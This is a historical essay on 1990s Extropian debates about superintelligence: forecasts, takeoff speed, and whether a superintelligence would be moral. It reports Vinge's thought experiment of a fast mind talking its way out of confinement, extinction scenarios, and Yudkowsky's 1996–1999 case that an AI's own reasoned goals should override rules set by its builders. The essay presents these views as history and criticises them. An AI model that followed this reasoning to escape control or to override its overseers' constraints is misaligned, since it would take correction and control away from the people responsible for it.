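# Superintelligence risk in 1990s transhumanist and Extropian discussions

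## The Extropians and the hope for a fast singularity, to 1996

The Extropians were technological optimists, most of them libertarians, who gathered in the late 1980s and the 1990s around a magazine, an institute in California and an email list. They formed one branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. They discussed machines far smarter than people, as well as life extension, space travel and the abolition of government. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who later did much to turn the dangers of such machines into a field of study, both took part in the group's discussions. In 1996 Yudkowsky advised building the machines as soon as possible.

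### The group and its mailing list

Max More, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, started the movement with a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow. The first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, came out in 1988 in 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait of the group that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel based partly on personal acquaintance (Goertzel, 2000). The mailing list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a first conference in 1994. By 1997, when the magazine moved to the web, it had several thousand subscribers. "Extropy", the opposite of entropy, was a metaphor for growth and self-improvement without a fixed end.

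More's principles included boundless expansion, self-transformation, "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", the idea that good social arrangements emerge without anyone planning them. Goertzel reports that Extropian doctrine explicitly ruled out socialist Extropians, and that the great majority wanted little or no government. People with those politics were unlikely to ask a government to slow a dangerous technology. Some of the group's heroes were also calm about what might become of humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel concedes that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and More himself imagined the improved human as benevolent, so the remark is poor evidence of what ordinary subscribers believed.

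Widely circulated lists of famous Extropians mix people who wrote on the mailing list with people its members admired. Goertzel names Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Other lists add Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, and Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, three men often suspected of having invented Bitcoin. The mailing list's archive contains Yudkowsky's own messages from 1996, and in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) answers a message by Finney. Participants remember Hanson, the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and the programmer Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko as regulars in the mid-1990s. Drexler joined several Extropians in a set of forecasts in 1995. Goertzel describes Minsky, Kelly and Kurzweil only as well-known names behind the movement, which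 doesn't show that any of them posted.

The public archives begin in July 1996. They hold roughly 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors from the list's remaining years, and Wei Dai hosts a copy. Subscribers to the earlier list had agreed to keep it private, so about five years of argument are not public. Claims about who first raised a worry on the list before mid-1996 therefore depend on people's memories and on what they printed elsewhere.

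### The vocabulary

Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, fits what people on the list had been discussing. They called a fully developed superintelligence a "Power", a word from Vernor Vinge's novels, and imagined several ways to create one. Uploading meant scanning a human brain and running it as a computer program, which could then run faster or be improved. A seed AI, the approach Yudkowsky came to favour, would start as a modest program able to rewrite its own code, and would make itself smarter until it far exceeded its makers. List members expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to provide the necessary computers, but they also feared its use as a weapon. A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from human-level to far superhuman intelligence, and a soft takeoff is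 a gradual one.

"Singularity" is the most ambiguous of these words. Vinge introduced it in a 1983 opinion article for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and older models of the future stop working. Other people used it for accelerating technology in general. *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001) reposted to the list a letter to a programmers' magazine that traced the word from a mathematical function going to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, "and then infinities again". Vinge's meaning is the relevant one here, though Yudkowsky's arithmetic, discussed later, also involves infinities.

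### Vinge's warning

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, which could design better ones in turn, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

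Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University as well as writing science fiction, quoted this passage with its proviso and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, set out to pursue them. He gave four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and smarter than people
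- large networks that wake up together with their users
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date on that trend. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has four years left as of late 2026.

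Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come. At a workshop in 1992, a minority had put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power, while most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the machines of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that hardware progress would then level off, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and the singularity would not happen.

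But he held that it would happen if it could, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against such an advance would only ensure that someone else made it first.

The remaining option was to control the machines, and Vinge considered two proposals. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. Vinge assumed that the prisoner would want to leave and gave no separate reason why a machine would. The thought experiment does show that confinement fails against a fast mind that wants to leave if its jailers intend to act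 on its advice, and they would have built it to use that advice.

The other proposal was to build rules into the machine, on the model of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous model. He did not claim that safe rules were impossible to write. His argument depends on how much safe rules would reduce the machine's ability and how hard the builders are competing, neither of which he measured.

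He said things could get "pretty bad" and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, though he did not think it the most frightening. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals and suggested that a superhuman civilisation might keep minds of human ability as components. Some might do nothing but signal processing, and others might be humanlike but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital.

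Vinge at first hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, the improvement of people through networks and interfaces, would be a safer path. He also thought it would probably be easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. But he ended up unsure whether it was safer. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different copy of the essay, Vinge (1993) warned that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", with an evolved habit of treating competition as deadly, and that a creature designed from scratch might turn out kinder. He thought even his best case, with immortality and good treatment for those who stayed unaltered, was too strange to fit the ordinary categories of good and evil. He believed people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions, but admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

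The optimists knew Vinge's work well. They had taken the word "Power" from him, and Finney told the list that he had first met the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters miss the event and come back to an Earth mysteriously empty of people. (Finney read the novel as implying that merging human minds, not advanced AI, had caused it.) Vinge had written about extinction, escape from confinement and the weakness of built-in rules in his essay three years before Yudkowsky called for a fast singularity, so the danger was not a later objection from an outsider.

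### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced two new web pages to the list on 18 November in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. One page was about raising human intelligence with existing technology. The other, "Staring into the Singularity", was meant to convey the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than human. It explained why discussing life after the singularity was futile and included what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

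The copy in circulation today, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), is a revision dated 27 May 2001, four and a half years after the announcement, so its wording is not reliable evidence of what list members read in 1996. Some of the original survives because Yudkowsky quoted it on the list within weeks. The essay's best-known argument has reached us through later readers, chiefly the philosopher David Chalmers, who dates it to 1996.

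That argument begins by changing the unit of time. The blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces its first lines: computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of *work*, then every two *subjective* years of work. The three statements are equivalent while people do the work, but not once machines of human ability do it, because a machine running twice as fast does two years of work in one. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes the sequence that follows: AI's speed doubles two years after it reaches human level, then again after one year, six months, three months and six weeks.

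The machines' speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. After *n* doublings, they run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4/2ⁿ years remain.

| Doublings completed | Speed (start = 1) | Time left before the four-year limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2 minutes |

Each doubling of speed takes the machines two years of their own time, so twenty doublings take them forty years. The explosion appears only when progress is measured in human time. After the twentieth doubling, the machines think about a million times faster than people, which is the ratio in Vinge's story of the locked house.

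The sum depends on four assumptions. Human-level AI must already exist, because the series starts from it and doesn't explain how it is achieved. The machines must together match the whole industry that was doubling computer speed every two years. Each doubling must take the same amount of work as the last, even if improvements become harder to find. And thinking must be the only thing that takes time. If each doubling also needs one month in a factory, which faster thinking cannot shorten, twenty doublings take five years and eight months. The total time then grows without limit as doublings are added, so speed no longer becomes infinite by any fixed date.

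Chalmers grants that physics would stop the series somewhere, but he thinks the argument keeps much of its force. Human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits, and a process that stopped far above human level would still deserve the name. He also notes that Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, had made the same argument in 1985. Yudkowsky added a date, 2021. Chalmers attributes it to the extrapolation of hardware trends and distrusts it because he thinks software is the bigger bottleneck. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and dropped both the date and the argument from hardware.

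Even if all its assumptions hold, the series implies only that machines become faster. Vinge had called a human-level mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and had doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce one human insight. Chalmers likewise treats the explosion of speed and the explosion of intelligence as logically independent, so that either could happen alone. If each generation of machines is also, say, 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, then both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the four years, but that gain in intelligence is a further assumption.

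Yudkowsky had an account of how speed might become intelligence. When a list member writing as Twirlip objected that the curve might level off, Yudkowsky (1996) replied on 3 December, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, by quoting his essay's definition of smartness. The definition covers what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. These depend on its "semantic primitives", the ideas it takes in whole, and on the structures it builds from them. He then described a "Perceptual Transcend", in which the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. After one such step, a mind would take in all of human knowledge in a flash, as a person takes in a picture. He thought this looked fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, and that the new mind could build further structures on top that a human brain could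 only simulate through billions of years of labour.

This answers Twirlip by naming a mechanism, though the mechanism might not work. Yudkowsky left open whether a qualitatively new layer of thought could be invented, and said that he had come up with the Perceptual Transcend in about thirty seconds. He also acknowledged a worst case, in which all progress became automatic and involved no conscious creativity.

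In the same message, Yudkowsky explained the Interim Meaning of Life. A person crosses a room to get a tissue, gets the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. Goals justify one another in chains like this, which end in goals that come from evolution or upbringing and have no justification. Yudkowsky defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself, and reasoned that such a goal would hold for every mind, whatever its origin. He could not find one, but thought a smarter mind might, since it would question all its goals automatically. Until then, the sensible goal was to find the Meaning by way of the singularity.

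The reasoning gives someone who accepts it a motive for wanting smarter minds to exist, but it does not show why they should come as fast as possible or that a self-justifying goal exists. It is also hard to reconcile with the essay's main theme. If Powers are incomprehensible, it is unclear how anyone could know what they would conclude about ethics. Yet Yudkowsky assured Twirlip that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off", provided that the Meaning could override whatever goals the builders had put in.

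That condition led Yudkowsky to oppose built-in rules, as Vinge did. But while Vinge expected machines with safe rules to lose in competition, Yudkowsky feared that the rules would interfere with a machine's own ethical reasoning and backfire "in a major, major way". His confidence also did not depend on human survival mattering unconditionally. If human lives had no objective meaning, he wrote, then ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He believed that they did have meaning, and told Twirlip that this belief was not all faith, but that his other grounds for it were unpublished.

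## How soon and how fast: the forecasts of 1997 and 1998

In his 1996 doubling argument, Yudkowsky started from human-level AI and left open when anyone would build it. In December 1997 Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, tried to supply dates. The published version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom compared the computing power of the human brain with that of the fastest supercomputers, then asked when people would know enough to write the software. Finney, Hanson and Sandberg commented on drafts.

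### Bostrom's arithmetic

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Bostrom assumed that each has about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and that each signal carries about 5 bits. Counting one operation per bit gives

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second,

which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

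Bostrom took his lower figure from Moravec, who had based it on the retina. Robot vision programs could already find the edges in an image, as the retina does, so Moravec could estimate how much computing replaces a given number of neurons. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave him 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1,000 per neuron. Bostrom saw no reason to think the cortex less redundant than the retina. But a simulation could run on so little computing power only if programmers could replace blocks of a thousand neurons with something more efficient, and he admitted that nobody yet knew enough about the cortex to do so.

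The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed, based on his reading of Moore's law, that this speed would double every 12 or 18 months. Reaching 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 6.1 doublings (log₂(10¹⁴ ÷ 1.5 × 10¹²)).

| Operations a second | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 12 months | Date, doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
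| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | none |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 to 2024 |

His upper dates fit the unrounded product, so he apparently rounded the number only when he wrote it down. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines of this size.

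Supercomputer speeds grew about as fast as Bostrom had forecast. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. On Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers, the American Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 and Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Speeds therefore doubled about every 15 months from 1997 to 2020, halfway between his two rates. The trend lasted longer than Bostrom was prepared to assume, since he had not expected Moore's law to have much predictive power after about 2012.

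This doesn't show that he was right about the brain. The same postscript describes the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate neurons in far more detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, some 200,000 times Moravec's figure. At Bostrom's rates of growth, computing power would take between 17 and 26 years to increase that much.

### Software, and a guess about danger

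Bostrom had little hope that the software would come from systems like CYC, into which a team had been entering facts and rules of thumb for more than a decade. He wanted a machine that learned as a child does. The usual method for training artificial neural networks was backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to its share of the error in the network's output. In the first version of the paper, Bostrom (1997) complained that this "doesn't scale well" and preferred Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. In the published version, he was less sure about Hebbian learning but gave more reasons for doubting backpropagation. He wrote that training time rose sharply beyond a few thousand neurons and that the method needed a detailed error signal, which real situations rarely provide.

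Bostrom looked to neuroscience for the brain's learning rules and initial wiring. He thought the evidence was against the bigger worry, which was that every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, leaving far too much wiring to copy. Researchers had redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and that cortex became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. And human intelligence had evolved too quickly for evolution to have built much specific knowledge into the new parts of the brain. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would know enough in fifteen years, by 2012.

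In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a leading image-recognition contest with a network of 650,000 neurons trained by backpropagation. Language models later got around the shortage of error signals as well, because they learn to predict the next word of a text, and the text itself contains the right answer. Their builders did not wait for neuroscience to discover the brain's learning rules. Bostrom was wrong about the method, but his view that a general learning procedure could do without much inborn structure has held up rather well.

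In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that presenting "the case for" superintelligence did not mean denying that there was a case against it, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. That date is now seven years away. In March 2025 the evaluator METR estimated that the best AI models could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It has since reported that the abilities that matter for AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". METR tests mostly software tasks, whereas Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field, including social skills.

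Bostrom discussed danger only near the end of the paper. He argued that every step towards superintelligence would be profitable, that armed forces would want it, and that there was no natural place to stop. He thought political resistance might appear as machines neared human level, because they could threaten the survival of the human species. But some people might not mind machines gradually replacing humans, and any attempt at a ban might fail because of profit, curiosity or ideology. He expected people to build superintelligence if someone found a way to guarantee safety, and probably even if nobody did. The 1997 version described a guarantee of "perpetual obedience", while the published version described a guarantee that the machines would never harm human beings.

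This is close to Vinge's argument from competition. It includes no probability of disaster and no account of how one would happen. So far, it looks accurate as a forecast of how developers would behave. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that the company described how AI was speeding up its research.

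### The debate of September 1998

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. AIs would help to design better AIs, funding would soar, and engineers could copy one machine's skills directly into the next. Other people on the list found this step the hardest to believe, and Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, organised a debate on Vinge's essay that turned largely on it. According to Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people, of whom 13 sent comments. Vinge replied to them, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks. (Bostrom's own comment dealt partly with the values a superintelligence would have.)

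Hanson (1998) saw timing as the issue in *Singularity*, a message of 7 September. He pointed out that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman machines and an unrecognisable world if the change had a billion years to happen. But Vinge was suggesting that it would start within decades and probably take a few years.

One of Hanson's two main objections was that people tend to make the easiest improvements first. An engineer that keeps making itself 1 per cent smarter will become infinitely smart in a finite time if each step is as hard as the last, but the steps usually get harder. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, so more schooling eventually adds less. Computers had been making chip designers more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips had become harder to design.

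Hanson's other objection was that a one-time gain in intelligence does not raise the rate of growth. Smarter or faster minds make some kinds of work cheaper, so output jumps to a higher level. If they double the output of an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, the economy still grows at 3 per cent afterwards unless the minds themselves keep improving. He added that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years in which human brains ran at the same speed, while a century of faster computing had made little difference to growth.

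Finney answered that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to affect growth, but would do most of it within a few decades. This is a fair reply to the historical evidence. Hanson granted it for the sake of argument and estimated that the economy might then double every two years, which would be much faster than in the past but perhaps still slower than Vinge had in mind.

More did not doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI. But the world already contained plenty of human-level intelligence, he argued, and human cognitive scientists had not managed to increase it. Even if superintelligence arrived suddenly, it would have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with people and companies that moved at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More therefore expected "a Surge,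 not a Singularity", though he made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robotics.

Vinge argued by analogy that the transition would be very fast. Evolution tests solutions in the world, whereas people can test them in their heads thousands of times faster, and computers would run such simulations faster still. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which he admitted in his replies would be "ever so much safer". The worst setting he could think of was a hard takeoff during an arms race, in which two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, took bigger and bigger risks in the final hours. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

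He also took the possibility of failure seriously. He proposed a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add only the same fixed amount of effectiveness, and large systems would keep failing because of their complexity. He did not assert that this was true, and he thought the singularity would look more likely if engineers began to get results from very powerful machines by unpredictable, biological methods. In that case, the best systems in ten or fifteen years might be easiest to describe as animals. Trained neural networks, whose behaviour nobody writes line by line, fit that description fairly well.

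On the list, Vinge called it foolish to bet on the outcome but ranked the possibilities by likelihood. He put a very hard takeoff from networks of many small processors first, and no singularity, because people never learned to manage complex software, second. He ranked the improvement of human minds and a gentle merging of people and machines into a kind of social superorganism next, as equally likely.

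### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky thought the best objection anyone had raised was More's doubt about the step beyond human level. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) answers it with a model of three quantities. Power is raw computing capacity, which hardly changes in the short run. Efficiency is how much intelligence a program gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence includes skill at programming, so a more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient and become more intelligent again. The AI has hit a bottleneck if these gains shrink towards nothing, and has passed what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point if each gain leads to another at least as large. Once it can also design better hardware, its power begins to rise too.

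Yudkowsky put no numbers on this. To illustrate, suppose that the first improvement adds 10 points to an AI's ability and each improvement leads to another *r* times as large.

| *r* | Points gained after 10 improvements | After 20 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.2 | 260 | 1,867 | none |
| 1.2 at first, then 0.1 lower each time | 83 | 84 | 84 |

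A small difference in *r* determines whether the process stalls or runs away. But if an AI uses up its best ideas first, as Hanson expected, *r* falls as the AI improves, and a process that looks explosive at the start can still stop. The table counts improvements, so it doesn't show how long they would take.

Yudkowsky thought the main bottleneck would be architecture, the overall design of the program. His example was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules of thumb but could not program itself for new subjects. An AI that understood its own architecture could invent new abilities. He guessed that this would happen somewhere below human level, and that the AI would then rapidly surpass it.

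He looked for reasons why More might be right. All people have roughly similar intelligence, he noted, so perhaps every mind gets stuck at about that level. But people do not rewire their own brains, a process their genes direct, so the human case might be weak evidence about a machine that redesigned itself. An AI with all human abilities would also have a computer's speed and precision, like a chess champion who could check a million moves in a fraction of a second. If an AI did get stuck at human level, he thought it could stay there for ten years at most.

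Yudkowsky (1998) posted extracts to the list on 7 September, in *Human AI to superhuman*. The next day Hanson asked where their conclusions came from, if not from other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work", and said that there was no example in nature of a mind that redesigned itself. He also cited the history of AI, which he saw as mostly failures, with a few great successes.

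Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message of 10 September, argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. Lenat himself had moved from EURISKO to CYC because he believed further progress depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson accepted that history contained sudden changes, but said they were changes in the growth rate. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, had not risen a hundredfold in a few years.

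Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to a shared model on 27 September. Hanson imagined an AI with a list of possible improvements, each of which would either fail or make it 10 per cent better. The AI would try the most promising ones first. Yudkowsky welcomed the argument but thought that it covered only one design at a time. He compared successive designs to the rungs of a ladder, each of which lengthens the climber's arms. A climber who cannot reach the next rung within a few tries will hang there until a human gives it a boost. Hanson replied that programmers also try their most promising architectures first, so returns could diminish from one design to the next as well. Yudkowsky needed a reason why they would not, and the ladder analogy does not provide one. Hanson had shown only that *r* might fall, not that it would fall below 1 before the machines far surpassed people.

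The debate was still going on years later. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down the curve of returns on investment it assumed and say which curves history had already ruled out.

AI companies now have some of the relevant data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's September 2026 post on speeding up its own research said that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by agents for every day of human work. Agents are AI systems that work through tasks on their own. AI is clearly helping to improve AI, a possibility that Hanson and More had not denied.

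They disputed how much each gain contributes to the next, which a count of workdays does not measure. To measure it, OpenAI would have to show how much faster its models improve because of the agents' work, with staff and computing power held constant. The chip designers Hanson described also got better tools every year, but Moore's law did not speed up.

A modest speed-up so far would fit More's view that fast machines would have to wait for slow people, but it might also come before the sudden rise that Yudkowsky expected. If agents did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the laboratory would work only twice as fast. If agents did 90 per cent, it would work ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times.

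## Would a superintelligence be moral? The argument of 1998 and 1999

The debate of September 1998 was mainly about speed, but it also raised the question of what a superintelligence would want. In 1996 Yudkowsky had assured the list that the Powers would be ethical and would not kill people. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message of 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure "that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". He thought they might do it for efficiency, even if people posed no threat to them.

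He favoured the singularity anyway. He wrote that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. He argued that some generation would eventually have to choose between the singularity and extinction, so he saw no point in delaying the choice. He said that his commitment would hardly change if the chances of the dark outcomes were anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent. In 1996 he had believed that human lives had an objective meaning, but by 1998 he was no longer sure.

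In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky reduced the fate of humanity to a few questions about what the Powers would need and value.

| Do the Powers need more atoms or computing power? | Do they value people? | What happens to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | They die |
| Yes | Yes | They become Powers or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | The Powers upgrade them by force, or let them live on until they choose to grow |
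| No | No | The Powers leave them alone or give them all the computing power they want |

He saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question, and the arguments changed from month to month. He concluded that he did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

### Park benches

Bostrom had taken a different view in his comment for Hanson's debate, which disputed Vinge's idea that nobody can predict the world after the singularity. He argued that because people will build the superintelligence, they can influence its values, and that its technology will let it reshape the world to fit those values. Anyone who knew the values could therefore predict a good deal. This argument requires the values to remain stable, and Bostrom thought they would. He considered it a mistake to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier goal, because he thought such rebellion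 was at most a tendency of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

In 2003 Bostrom used paperclips instead, and in 2012 he gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He had already made this claim in the 1998 comment, but with little of the later alarm. The paperclip machine results from a mistake by well-meaning programmers. In 1998 Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence unintended values, then turned to what would happen if nobody made such a mistake.

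Yudkowsky also considered machines with arbitrary goals, which he rated "very slightly plausible" in *Singularity Analysis*, and he warned that nobody should try to build one. He argued that an AI would keep redesigning itself, and that a goal without any justification might drop out at any redesign. The AI could work out a justified goal again if it lost one, but an unjustified goal would not come back because nothing else in the AI's reasoning led to it. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there was some point beyond which the justified goals were certain to win.

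If each redesign carries a 1 per cent risk of losing the goal, the goal has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 redesigns and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. But an AI that wants park benches can foresee that a successor without this goal would make fewer of them, so it has a reason to be careful. If its growing skill halves the risk with each redesign, the goal has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if the AI is careless with its own goals or has some reason to give them up.

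### The Prime Directive and the interim goal system

Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would have such a reason, and he had designed an AI around that idea. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky 1998) announced his half-finished design for a seed AI on the same day, 7 September. Its section "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws" told programmers never to let "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the AI. He called it "coercion" when programmers fixed a goal or rule in the AI without a justification the AI could check.

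The Australian writer Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky answered that he had not called the directive easy or even achievable, only something to try for and never to break on purpose. He offered a blunter version, "No damn coercions and no damn lies", under which programmers would check the reasoning behind the goals, make sure the AI knew it could be wrong, and otherwise let it decide for itself. His worry was more practical than philosophical. People had come to believe from Asimov's stories that robots need laws to keep them in order, and Yudkowsky feared that investors and managers would insist on such laws. As in 1996, he thought they would backfire.

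Another list member suggested not programming the AI to want anything. Yudkowsky agreed that such an AI would not rebel, since human urges to dominate come from evolution, but said that it would not do anything else either. He thought it needed at least one goal from the start, and that the goal had to be one the AI could have reached by its own reasoning and could later reconsider.

The interim goal system was meant to supply that goal. Yudkowsky wrote out its logic for Bostrom in February 1999, and it runs roughly as follows:

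1. The AI does not know whether anything is worth doing. Either some goal *G* has a value other than zero, with unknown probability *p*, or every goal has zero value.
2. If every goal has zero value, all choices are equally good, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer one choice to another.
3. The difference in expected value between choices *a* and *b* is therefore *p* × (*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)), where *V* is the value of a choice if *G* exists. As long as *p* is above zero, its size does not affect which choice is better. The AI can act as if *G* exists without believing that it does.
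4. The AI does not know what *G* is, but a superintelligence would be better placed to find it and achieve it. So the AI has a reason to become more intelligent.
5. When it discovers *G*, it drops the interim goal and pursues *G*.

If the argument is used to decide whether people should hurry to build such an AI, it relies on two large assumptions. One is that a correct goal exists and is the same for every mind. Yudkowsky stated this in January 1999 as a rule of the philosophy he called Externalism, which treated the question of what to do as the same kind of question as what the mass of a particle is. He did not claim to know that the rule was true. When Finney asked him in December whether objective morality existed, Yudkowsky replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know", and that he hoped so.

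The other assumption is that a mind which discovers the correct goal will act on it. Philosophers call something close to this moral internalism, the view that recognising a duty is enough to give someone a motive. Bostrom denied this, a position philosophers confusingly call "externalism". The comparison with physics doesn't support this assumption, because learning the mass of a particle doesn't make anyone want to do anything.

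The list of possibilities in step 1 is also incomplete. Things may matter to people even if no goal is correct for every mind. In that case, a superintelligence that dismantled humanity would destroy something they value, so the possibility does not cancel out. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this by September 2000, when he wrote that an AI could have default goals in case there was no "meaning of life".

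### The exchange of December 1998

On 4 December Bostrom attacked Yudkowsky's premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that they could all write down many similar truths. If one of these was that people now alive should have the chance to survive, he argued, then it was not clearly right to cause a singularity no matter what. If a year's delay would greatly improve everyone's chances, the right thing would be to wait.

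Yudkowsky replied that torture for fun was, "with at least 90% probability, not right", and that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He also said he would not grossly violate ordinary morality to reach the singularity. But he wanted superintelligences to decide whether humanity survived. He argued that if saving people was moral, they would work this out and do it, and if it wasn't, people should not impose their guesses. He admitted that "we have a REAL problem" if superintelligences did not follow morality, but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

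Bostrom thought it quite possible that a superintelligence would be immoral. In a reply that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, he pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and said he did not see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He thought a superintelligence should be able to recognise good and bad, but that whether it acted accordingly would depend on how much weight it gave to morality in its plans. He therefore wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives, preferably tied to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

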